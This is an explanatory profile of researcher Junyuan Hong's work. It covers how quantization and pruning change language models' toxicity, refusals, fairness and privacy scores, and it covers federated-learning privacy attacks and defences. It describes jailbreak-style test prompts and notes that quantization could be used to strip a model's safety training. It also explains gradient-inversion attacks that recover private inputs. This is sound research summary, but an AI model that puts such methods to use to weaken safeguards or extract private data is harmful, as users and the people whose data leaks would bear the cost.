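# Junyuan Hong on How Compressing Language Models Affects Their Trustworthiness and Safety

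## Junyuan Hong's career, and how models are compressed and tested

Junyuan Hong is a machine-learning researcher at the National University of Singapore who works on the privacy, fairness and safety of AI systems, often where those goals compete with cost. Some of this work is on compressing large language models, which means making trained models smaller or cheaper to run. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually check a compressed model with ordinary tests of knowledge and language. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) also tested whether compressed models still avoided abusive text, protected private details and treated men and women alike. Hong is joint first author of the paper, which has fifteen authors, some at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

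Hong earned a bachelor's degree in physics, with a minor in computer science, from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2015, and a master's degree in computer science there in 2018. He then went to Michigan State University for a doctorate under Jiayu Zhou, which he finished in 2023. Many of his papers from those years deal with federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their raw data. He next became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Texas at Austin with Zhangyang (Atlas) Wang, a co-author of the compression study, and later spent time at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. The National University of Singapore now lists him as an assistant professor in its Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

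Hong studies privacy, trustworthy models and AI for dementia care, nearly always with collaborators. The dementia projects include conversational programs for older adults with mild cognitive impairment and methods for detecting early decline at home. He also uses these projects to test his ideas about privacy and fairness.

### Why developers compress models

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 13 billion weights needs about 26 GB of memory. At 8 bits per weight it needs 13 GB, and at 4 bits 6.5 GB. Another way to save memory is to use a smaller model. One with 7 billion weights at 16 bits takes 14 GB, nearly the same as the 13-billion-weight model at 8 bits. *Decoding Compressed Trust* compares these two models, and anyone with a fixed amount of memory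 faces the same choice.

Some people can run the largest models only if the models are compressed. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) needed five 80 GB graphics processors to run OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, at 16 bits per weight. At 3 bits, the model shrank to about 63 GB, fit on one processor and ran about 3.25 times faster. It ran faster because smaller weights take less time to fetch from memory. The processor has to fetch them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, and this takes longer than the arithmetic.

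In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran a 13-billion-weight model at 30 tokens a second on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. A model that fits on a laptop works offline, and the user's text never has to leave the machine.

### Quantization: GPTQ and AWQ

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the weight can take fewer values. Suppose the allowed values are evenly spaced from -1 to 1. Eight bits give 256 values, and a weight of 0.30 is rounded to about 0.302. Four bits give 16 values, and the weight becomes 0.333. Three bits give only 8 values, spaced 0.286 apart, and the weight becomes 0.429, an error of more than 40 per cent. Practical methods fit a separate grid of values to each row or small group of weights, so that one unusually large weight does not widen the gaps between values for the whole model.

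The simplest method, rounding every weight to its nearest allowed value, works well enough at 8 bits but fails badly at 3. When Frantar and colleagues rounded OPT-175B to 3 bits this way, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 8.34 to about 7,300. With their own method, GPTQ, it rose only to 8.68.

GPTQ allows larger changes to individual weights when they keep each layer's output closer to the original. A layer is one stage of the model's computation, treated here as a matrix of weights W that multiplies a set of inputs X. GPTQ first runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and records the layer's inputs. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small.

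GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Suppose two inputs always take the same value and have weights of 0.30 and 0.50. If the first weight is rounded to 0.333, lowering the second to 0.467 leaves the output unchanged, and GPTQ then rounds 0.467. It calculates the size of each adjustment from the inverse of the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which describes how the inputs vary together across the calibration text. When it reaches the last columns, few unrounded weights remain to compensate for their errors. After finishing a block of layers, GPTQ runs the calibration text through the rounded block so that it can fit the next block to the inputs that block will receive.

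AWQ does not use this compensation. Lin and colleagues found that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a model's weights matter far more than the rest, and that these weights cannot be identified by their size. They rounded a model with 6.7 billion weights to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then restored 1 per cent of its channels to 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply one input. Perplexity fell only to 22.37 when they restored the channels with the largest weights, but fell to 11.39 when they restored those with the largest inputs, or activations.

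Hardware handles a mixture of 16-bit and 3-bit weights poorly, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies their weights by some factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the rounding error shrinks. On the 3-bit grid described above, plain rounding turns 0.30 into 0.429. If 0.30 is first doubled to 0.60, it rounds to 0.714, and half of that is 0.357, which is closer to 0.30. Too large a factor can stretch the range of the whole group and coarsen the grid for every other weight in it. In the same 6.7-billion-weight model, a factor of 2 gave better results than a factor of 4. AWQ therefore tries a range of scaling strengths for each layer and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

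GPTQ depends more on calibration data than AWQ does. It uses the data to calculate corrections to individual weights, while AWQ mainly needs the average size of each input. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can therefore overfit, preserving the model's behaviour on text like the calibration sample at the expense of other text.

### Pruning: magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others at full precision. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero and needs no calibration data. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as a common baseline that performs poorly on large models. One weakness is that a small weight can multiply a very large input, so removing that weight changes the output a great deal.

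Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, who also co-wrote GPTQ, reported in *SparseGPT* (2023) that they could remove at least half the weights of OPT-175B in a single pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. SparseGPT applies the idea behind GPTQ to pruning. It again uses calibration inputs and an inverse matrix, this time to find the weights whose removal changes a layer's output least. It removes those weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.

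Wanda, the method of *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), omits the adjustment. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the overall size of its input across the calibration text, which *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) writes as |w| × ‖x‖. A weight of 0.30 with an input of size 10 scores 3.0, and a weight of 0.80 with an input of size 2 scores 1.6. Wanda would delete the second weight because its score is lower, while magnitude pruning would delete the first because the weight itself is smaller. Wanda compares scores only among the weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its connections.

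When zeros are scattered through a matrix, a processor has to keep track of where they are, which can take as much work as the arithmetic it avoids. The 2:4 pattern solves this by requiring two zeros in every group of four consecutive weights. The hardware can then store the two remaining values with a short tag for their positions, and recent Nvidia processors skip the zeros when they multiply. However, a group with three important weights must still lose one of them. *Decoding Compressed Trust* uses 2:4 pruning with all three methods. This cuts the stored values of a 13-billion-weight model from 26 GB to 13 GB, close to the size of the same model at 8 bits.

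*Compressed Large Language Models*, from VITA-group and LLNL, is the study's public collection of models. It contains pruned versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 13B Chat and Vicuna 13B, along with versions quantized to 3, 4 and 8 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. Each calibration set had only 128 samples, so a different random draw yields a slightly different compressed model. Hong's group therefore repeated the compression three times with different draws for the 3-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 Chat.

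### What the DecodingTrust benchmark measures

Frantar and colleagues evaluated GPTQ using perplexity and a few standard question sets. In their ethics statement, they called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, particularly bias. *Decoding Compressed Trust* includes one standard test, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. It reports the MMLU results alongside those from a much broader benchmark.

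In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues built that benchmark for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, and extended it to open models. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of the field, counts it among the first holistic evaluations of its kind. The benchmark has eight dimensions, most of which combine existing tests with new prompts designed to make the model misbehave.

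Three dimensions concern robustness, meaning whether the model answers correctly under difficult conditions. For adversarial robustness, the tester replaces a few words of a sentence with typos or synonyms chosen to mislead, then asks, for instance, whether a film review is positive. For out-of-distribution robustness, the review may be written in mock-Shakespearean English, or the question may concern an event later than the model's training data, with "I don't know" among the options. The third dimension is robustness to adversarial demonstrations, which are misleading worked examples in the prompt. For instance, several examples may contain a meaningless word such as "cf" and carry the same false label, and the tester checks whether the model repeats that label when the word appears again.

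In one privacy test, researchers give a model the name of someone in a public archive of Enron Corporation emails and ask for that person's email address, which the model may have memorized in training. The test leaves out Enron's own addresses, because a model could guess them from the person's name. In other privacy tests, researchers place a made-up phone number or password in a conversation and try to extract it later. In the ethics tests, the model labels short accounts of people's behaviour "wrong" or "not wrong", sometimes with an added excuse such as "But it was accidental." In the fairness tests, the model predicts a person's income from a short description. One measure of unfairness in these tests, the equalized odds difference, compares error rates for men and women whose true incomes fall in the same bracket.

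To test for stereotypes, Wang and colleagues wrote statements about 24 demographic groups on 16 topics and counted how often a model agreed. They repeated the test with three system prompts, which are the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's text. The first was neutral, the second told the model to ignore its content rules, and the third told it to be prejudiced against the group. Toxicity tests use prompts meant to elicit abusive text, and an automatic classifier rates the replies.

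*Decoding Compressed Trust* runs 33 test cases from the benchmark and combines the results into one score per dimension, from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. It counts a drop of more than 5 points from the uncompressed model's score as substantial.

Refusals can lower or raise these scores, depending on the test. The study's refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model either declines to answer or answers with something outside the allowed options, so a model that ignores the required format can appear to refuse. In tests scored on accuracy, such as the robustness tests, these replies count as mistakes. Llama 2 13B Chat does badly on questions about recent events largely because it tends not to begin with the answer label, and the scoring program cuts the reply off before the label appears. In the stereotype tests, declining to answer counts as not agreeing with the stereotype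 and raises the score. A refusal also helps in the toxicity tests, because the classifier rates the polite refusal itself as low in toxicity.

Hong's group changed the original scoring rules for ethics and fairness because open models of this size refuse so often that few answers remain to score. If a model is given 100 immoral actions, refuses to judge 60 and calls 20 of the other 40 acceptable, its error rate is 50 per cent under the original rule, which leaves refusals out. The revised rule treats each refusal as a sign that the model recognized the action as immoral, so the error rate falls to 20 per cent. In the fairness tests, the revised rule counts refusals as failures. Failures that fall equally on both groups do not count as unfair, so a model that refused to predict anyone's income would get a perfect fairness score despite being useless for the task.

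## Which compressed models stay trustworthy, and why ordinary test scores do not show it

*Decoding Compressed Trust* applies these tests to three open models, each with 13 billion weights. Meta trained the first, Llama 2, only to continue text. It made the second, Llama 2 Chat, by training Llama 2 further, first on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its replies. The third, Vicuna, is an older chatbot trained on example conversations without reinforcement learning. Hong's group compared compressed versions of each model with the original and with its 7-billion-weight counterpart.

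The smaller models beat the 13-billion-weight models by more than 5 points in three or four of the eight dimensions, always including fairness. The larger models did better on MMLU, ethics and resisting misleading worked examples. In Llama 2, which has no chat training, the gaps in both directions were wider by 10 to 52 points. Someone with 14 GB of memory therefore has to choose between two sets of strengths, and the larger model is worth choosing only if it keeps its strengths after compression.

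### What quantization and pruning did to the scores

Quantization to 8 bits per weight changed almost nothing. No score fell by as much as 3 points in any of the three models, and the 8-bit versions kept both the strengths and weaknesses of the originals. This was also true of Llama 2, which had no safety training, so the stability does not depend on such training.

Pruning half the weights saves about as much memory as 8-bit quantization but did far more damage to trustworthiness. *Decoding Compressed Trust* found that pruned models lost more than 5 points in at least three dimensions of trustworthiness. The losses were hard to predict because pruning's effect on most dimensions varied by model. For instance, pruning made Vicuna much fairer, but not the other two models.

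Hong's group then quantized Llama 2 Chat further. At 4 bits, with either GPTQ or AWQ, it scored no more than 5 points below the original on any dimension. It also scored higher on MMLU than the uncompressed 7-billion-weight model, which needs about twice the memory. Its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ, and its fairness score rose by more than 5 points.

At 3 bits, the ordinary test, MMLU, understated some of the losses in trustworthiness. The GPTQ version lost about 8 points on MMLU, but about 30 on out-of-distribution robustness and about 50 on toxicity. AWQ lost less, dropping only 3 points on MMLU and no more than 5 in six of the eight trustworthiness dimensions, but it lost about 10 points in fairness and became clearly worse at resisting misleading examples.

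Hong's group warn that someone could deliberately use GPTQ quantization to undo a model's safety training while preserving most of its ability. Anyone with the weights can also do this in other ways, so the greater danger is probably that a developer will undo the safety training by accident and check only the model's MMLU score.

### Why the 3-bit GPTQ model failed

According to *Decoding Compressed Trust*, this happened because the model had stopped following instructions. The system prompt told Llama 2 Chat not to include toxic content. At higher precision the model responded to 10 to 60 per cent of the toxicity prompts and refused the rest, while the 3-bit GPTQ version responded to 80 per cent. In the out-of-distribution tests, the instructions asked for "positive" or "negative", but the model wrote "pos", "neg" or nothing at all.

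To check this explanation, Hong's group ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on tasks such as writing and role play. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Bits per weight | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 6.85 | 6.99 |
| 4 | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 6.42 |

The collapse appears in the same model that failed on toxicity, and AWQ avoided both failures. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 grades the answers for correctness and helpfulness, and a model whose writing had broken down in general would also score 2.89. The abusive text is a real harm and more serious than the 30-point loss, part of which is a matter of format, since a model that writes "neg" for "negative" may have understood the film review.

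The random choice of calibration data also affected trustworthiness. With GPTQ, scores for fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples varied between the three copies of the model by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 points at 3 bits. MMLU scores did not reveal this variation. No 3-bit copy was best on every measure, and AWQ copies that did well on out-of-distribution robustness did much worse on stereotypes.

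### Whether the gains in ethics and fairness are real

A compressed model can appear more ethical than the original without being so. Refusals can raise these scores, as the previous section explained, and with so many tests, some scores will improve by chance. Hong's group investigated both gains using the GPTQ versions of Llama 2 Chat.

The ethics score combines four tasks, and the main gain came from one of them, in which the description of an immoral act includes an excuse. The 4-bit model accepted far fewer of these excuses than the original and refused to answer less often. The revised scoring rule counts a refusal as a correct answer, so the drop in refusals cannot explain the gain. However, this task measures only how often a model approves of immoral acts, so the 4-bit model could have improved by becoming more likely to call any act wrong, without understanding more. The example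 in *Decoding Compressed Trust* of a 4-bit model judging such a case correctly is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the model draws on solid moral knowledge.

How compression affects fairness depends on the number of bits. The 8-bit model looked fairer largely because it refused more than half the questions, for men and women alike, which made it little use for predicting income. The 4-bit model refused no more often than the original model. Its equalized odds difference (the gap in error rates between men and women) fell by more than 0.2 when the prompt contained 16 worked examples balanced between the sexes, but hardly changed when the prompt contained none.

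The 22-point rise in the ethics score with GPTQ is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is several times the variation between copies. The rise of about 9 points with AWQ could more easily be chance. Hong's group found similar gains at 4 bits in Llama 2 and Vicuna, but they note that gains tend to occur where the original model did badly, and a low score has more room to rise. The improvement in ethics vanished at 3 bits. The group suggests that moderate quantization brings out abilities hidden in the original model, but they do not identify a mechanism. These results are not a good reason to quantize a model in the hope of making it more ethical.

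### The argument for testing performance and trustworthiness together

Compression can change a model's trustworthiness while leaving its benign performance (results on ordinary tasks with no adversary) nearly intact. The size and direction of the change depend on the compression method, the model and the calibration data. A developer therefore has to test each compressed model's trustworthiness rather than infer it from the model's MMLU score or somebody else's tests of a similar model.

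The effect of compression on trustworthiness depends on the method, the model and the data. Because 4-bit quantization does not affect every model in the same way, one careful study cannot show how it will affect all of them.

Hong has argued more generally that pursuing one aspect of trust alone can harm others. The 3-bit AWQ copies are a small example, since a developer who picked a copy for its robustness could get the one most likely to agree with stereotypes. GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on sample text, with no separate objective for refusals or fairness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) similarly criticizes the field's reliance on perplexity and accuracy, and proposes protecting the weights critical to fairness and safety.

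The advice in *Decoding Compressed Trust* is milder than its argument. The paper recommends quantization over pruning. It also recommends starting from a trustworthy model, because 8-bit and 4-bit versions roughly inherit the original's scores, so Llama 2 Chat is a better starting point than Vicuna. It advises running the full set of tests only on heavily compressed models that depend on calibration data. Developers should then choose among copies based on which dimensions matter for their use. The paper calls 4 bits a "sweet spot" for efficiency and trustworthiness, but work from 2026 supports its argument better than it supports this claim about 4 bits.

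### Refusals in 4-bit models

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized model that still writes well needs safety tests. The study covered six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar rated the quality of their text with three automatic measures, two based on comparison with reference answers and one on coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

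Of the 11 models quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, seven kept their text quality while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. One of its quality scores rose by more than 8 points, so a developer looking only at quality would have thought the model had improved. The size of these falls depends partly on how refusals are counted. When a language model judged the replies, the largest changes in refusal rate were still large, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second, stronger judge agreed with the first on about 90 per cent of replies, and its labels still showed the same models to be dangerous.

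Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, quality and safety rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. None of the quality measures tested could therefore replace a safety test. This strongly supports evaluating quality and safety together, and it weakens the claim that 4-bit compression is generally safe.

The format matters as well as the number of bits. Many people run models on their own computers in a file format called GGUF, and a popular 4-bit option in that format is Q4_K_M. In Kadadekar's tests, no Q4_K_M model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, as scored by the judge model.

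### How the rounding error decides the direction

Quantization changes a model's weights, and perhaps any change of that size would weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one setting, the model had to continue from the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request. In the other, it received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

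The 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in the first setting. An automatic judge found harmful content in 24.2 per cent of its replies, up from 18.0 per cent. Kaya, who labelled the replies without knowing which version had written them, found a larger increase of 19 points, though with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). In the second setting, Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after compression (34.8 per cent, down from 45.0). But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

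To find the cause, Kaya built models with weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error (the 4-bit weights minus W). Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting it to -1 reverses every error. Other versions had the same errors in shuffled positions, or random noise of the same size.

The evidence points to the particular pattern of rounding, rather than the size of the error alone, as the main cause of the change in behaviour. Shuffled and random errors of the same size shifted behaviour by an average of only +0.4 points in Qwen and -1.1 in Llama. With the real error, the shift was almost proportional to a, at about +4.6 points per unit in Qwen and -7.2 in Llama. Reversing the error also reversed the direction of both estimates, although neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. The comparison is limited because it used only six shuffled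 or random versions per model, and some of them shifted Llama's behaviour by 6 or 7 points.

This would explain why calibration data mattered so much in the 2024 study, since GPTQ rounds the weights differently when it is given a different calibration sample. It may also explain why the ethics score rose at 4 bits, if the rounding happened to push the model towards condemning the acts described, though nobody has tested that.

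Kaya's results also limit the instruction-following explanation. It fits a 3-bit model that can no longer hold a conversation, but at 4 bits behaviour changed without a comparable breakdown. Applying half the real rounding error barely worsened Llama's prediction of ordinary text but lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, worsened Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than the standard format did, without changing its refusals.

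Comparing a few replies from the original and the compressed model would reveal little about how compression affects trustworthiness. Even at 8 bits, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts in the first setting, in both directions, while the overall rate stayed about the same. The models have to be compared by their rates over many prompts.

### Other comparisons of compression methods

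In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested 17 pairings of a model with a compression method and found no relation between safety and how much ordinary performance survived (a rank correlation of -0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant either, though 17 pairings are too few to rule out a moderate link. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics did follow performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90, so ordinary scores are more informative about some dimensions than the 2024 argument might suggest. Quantization again did better than pruning overall, but 4-bit GPTQ kept only 84 per cent of the original safety score in Llama 3.1 8B and 87 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

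*Decomposed Trust* (2025) extends the question to low-rank factorization, which replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two thinner ones. The effects were again mixed. The paper reports that resistance to adversarial text generally improved, but fairness declined, as did ethical judgement when the prompt contained no worked examples.

In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, and quantization again ranked above pruning, as it had in 2024. Unlike in 2024, GPTQ usually scored higher than AWQ, and at 3 bits it lost less than 2 points overall in the two Qwen models tested. They did not test refusals, and their overall scores can hide large changes on individual measures. When they pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, ethics fell from 81 to 60 and fairness rose from 36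 to 72, but the average dropped by only 4 points.

### Why the studies disagree about 4 bits

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. *Decoding Compressed Trust* does not directly test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Its toxicity score measures how abusive a reply is, so a polite reply that helped with something harmful would score well. The paper also averages results from several tasks into each score. A 4-bit model could therefore stay within 5 points on all eight dimensions and still refuse dangerous requests much less often.

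Size probably matters too. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ and GPTQ cut refusals by 62 and 68 points in the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, by 23 and 21 in the 3-billion-weight version, and by 16 and 12 in Mistral 7B. The models in the 2024 study had 13 billion weights. If the trend continues, compression would have cut their refusals less, but neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested a model that large, and the safety losses in *UNICOMP* were in models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

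The choice of measure and the size of the model cannot explain everything, because the 2026 studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused far less after AWQ or GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and found that the model complied less often with GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and different rounding software. If behaviour depends on the particular rounding error, two files labelled "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ, 4-bit" can behave differently, and a safety result applies only to the file tested.

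The evidence for 8 bits is much more consistent. Hong's group found only losses smaller than 3 points, Kadadekar found that refusals changed by at most 2.6 points as scored by a judge, and none of Kaya's 8-bit models changed significantly after correcting for multiple tests. Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever memory allows. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M has the best record in the two refusal studies, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M models after the full set of checks.

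## How private data leaks from models, and Hong's work on preventing it

The privacy tests in *Decoding Compressed Trust* cover only what a finished model reveals in its replies. Private data can also leak when devices train a model together, or when an organization includes it in a prompt to another company's model. Hong has worked on all of these problems.

### What devices reveal during federated learning

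In federated learning, a server sends a model to many devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the new weights, which the server averages before starting another round. *Federated Adversarial Debiasing for Fair and Transferable Representations* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of smartwatches that learn to recognize handwashing from their users' movements. The server never receives the recordings, but the new weights depend on them, so sending weights instead of data does not by itself keep the data private.

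A single layer is enough to show the problem. Suppose a device trains on one example x, and the layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases, which are constants added to the outputs. Training uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error L changes with each weight and bias. After one ordinary training step, the server can work out the gradient from the change in the weights and the step size. For the layer's output number i, the chain rule gives:

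∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · x  and  ∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, the private input. If x is (0.2, 0.9) and ∂L/∂zᵢ is -0.5, the weight gradients are -0.10 and -0.45 and the bias gradient is -0.5. Dividing gives 0.2 and 0.9. This works for any output whose bias gradient is not zero. If the device averages its gradient over several examples, the division gives a mixture of them.

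With deep networks, the attacker often has to search for the image instead. The attacker starts with a made-up image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and alters the image until its gradient matches the one the device sent. This attack, known as deep gradient leakage, can recover recognizable pictures. A common defence is to add random noise to the gradient before the device sends it.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, estimate how much a given piece of noise would spoil the recovered image, without running the attack. Haobo Zhang and Hong are joint first authors. Their inversion influence function is:

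error in the recovered input ≈ ‖(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jn‖

Here n is the noise, and the matrix J describes how the gradient changes when the input changes. Suppose raising one pixel by 1 changes the gradient by 10. Noise of size 1 then causes an error of only 0.1 in the attacker's estimate of that pixel. If raising the pixel by 1 changes the gradient by only 0.1, the same noise causes an error of 10. Noise therefore protects best in the directions where the gradient depends least on the input.

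In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the estimate roughly tracked the attack's actual error and was most accurate for a linear model. A version that needs less computation also tracked how much text an attacker recovered from BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. Noise of the same size gave very different protection depending on its direction, as the formula predicts, and in the worst directions the attacker could still recover the digit.

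Random noise also protected some images, and some digits, much less than others, so a developer who reports only the average error could leave some people's data exposed. Networks whose weights started as uniform random numbers between -0.5 and 0.5 leaked more than networks initialized with either of two standard methods, Kaiming and Xavier.

The function assumes an attacker can recover the input perfectly when there is no noise. Real attacks on deep networks often can't, so the estimate can overstate the present risk. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the estimate is less accurate for highly non-linear networks.

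### Fairness and limited computing power

A model trained by federated learning may work worse for minority groups. One remedy is to train a second model, called a discriminator, to guess a person's group from the main model's internal representation of the data, while training the main model to make that guess fail. The server normally needs to know everyone's group to do this, but in the method of Hong and colleagues, the group label stays on the device. Each device trains its own copy of the discriminator, and the server averages the copies. Users can skip the discriminator and still join the ordinary training.

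If one group takes part only rarely, the discriminator can learn to ignore it. The method therefore gives extra weight to a group when the discriminator does badly on it. The discriminator's updates depend on the data behind them, so they might still reveal the group labels. Hong's team suggests adding noise to the training for strict protection.

*Efficient Split-Mix Federated Learning for On-Demand and In-Situ Customization* (2022), which Hong co-wrote, deals with devices that have unequal computing power. It replaces one wide network with several narrow ones, say eight. A less powerful phone might train two of them in each round, while a laptop trains all eight. Users can then choose a model's size by choosing how many narrow networks to combine, averaging their outputs, without pruning or quantizing a large model afterwards.

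### Differential privacy

Noise gives a guarantee only if there is enough of it to hide the largest effect that one record could have. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small amount added to the limit. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so if an output has a 10 per cent chance without a person's record, it has at most about a 27 per cent chance, plus δ, with the record included. Anyone who sees the output therefore learns only a limited amount about whether the record was included.

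### Writing a prompt from private examples with DP-OPT

Suppose a hospital wants a cloud model to sort messages from patients. Including a few real messages in the prompt, with the right answers, would help the model but would also reveal those messages to the company that runs it. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a small model on the hospital's own computers to turn the private examples into a general instruction for the cloud model.

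If the small model writes the instruction on its own, it may copy the private examples into it. DLN-1, an earlier method for writing prompts automatically, did this with a set of film reviews. One of its prompts contained three of them almost word for word, including "buy the movie milk when the tv cow is free". When Hong's group told the model to invent new examples instead, the visible copies disappeared, but an attacker could still often tell which reviews the model had used.

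DP-OPT first has the local model attempt the task on the private examples, using a simple starting instruction, and records which answers are right. It then draws a random batch of examples and divides it into small, non-overlapping groups. For the film reviews, there were 205 groups of five. The local model processes each group separately, along with its own right and wrong answers, and proposes the first token of a better instruction.

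Each group's proposal counts as one vote. DP-OPT keeps only the ten most popular tokens, adds random noise to their counts and picks the winner. Each private example belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote, and the noise hides a difference of that size. All the groups then continue from the winning token and vote on the next one. If no token has a clear enough lead, DP-OPT repeats the vote with a new batch, and if there is still no clear winner, it ends the instruction. Each vote uses up some of the privacy budget, so the instruction has to be short, at most 50 tokens in these experiments.

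DP-OPT writes several instructions in this way and tests them on a separate set of private examples. It then picks one through another noisy selection, which favours instructions that produce more correct answers. Only the chosen instruction goes to the cloud model.

The main experiments used Vicuna 7B as the local model and DaVinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, as the cloud model. Two of the four tasks were judging whether film reviews (SST-2) and other short texts (Mpqa) were positive or negative. The other two were sorting questions into six types (Trec) and deciding whether a sentence was relevant to a disaster. The privacy budget was ε = 8, with δ equal to 1 divided by the number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

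| Prompt sent to the cloud model | SST-2 | Trec | Mpqa | Disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruction only | 92.4 | 51.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| DP-OPT | 92.2 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Same voting method without noise | 92.4 | 71.5 | 85.8 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Five private examples in the prompt | 94.7 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 69.0 | 82.9 |

On average, DP-OPT came within 1.5 points of putting private examples in the prompt. However, most of its gain over the starting instruction came from Trec, and it gained nothing on SST-2. Some of its prompts hardly differed from the starting instruction. Two of the three for the disaster task only added a stray heading from the template, yet accuracy still rose by more than 2 points. The prompts also transferred less reliably to other models. On the disaster task, Llama 2 70B scored 42.9 per cent with DP-OPT and 69.6 per cent with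 private examples.

A budget of 8 is common in research but gives a weak formal guarantee. The multiplier e^8 is about 2,980, so an output with a 1-in-10,000 chance without someone's record could have a chance of about 30 per cent with it. Hong's group ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the private data, and the attack was far less successful than this limit allows. The usual score for such attacks is the chance of ranking a true member above a non-member, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On the film reviews, the attack scored 77 per cent against DLN-1 and 52 per cent against DP-OPT. It scored only 51 per cent against the voting method without noise, which suggests that voting provided most of the measured protection. The noise is still necessary for the formal guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

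DP-OPT protects only the examples used to write the prompt. When the hospital later uses the cloud model to sort a new message, the company receives the full message. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, so it is weaker for a patient with many records in the data.

### What finished language models reveal

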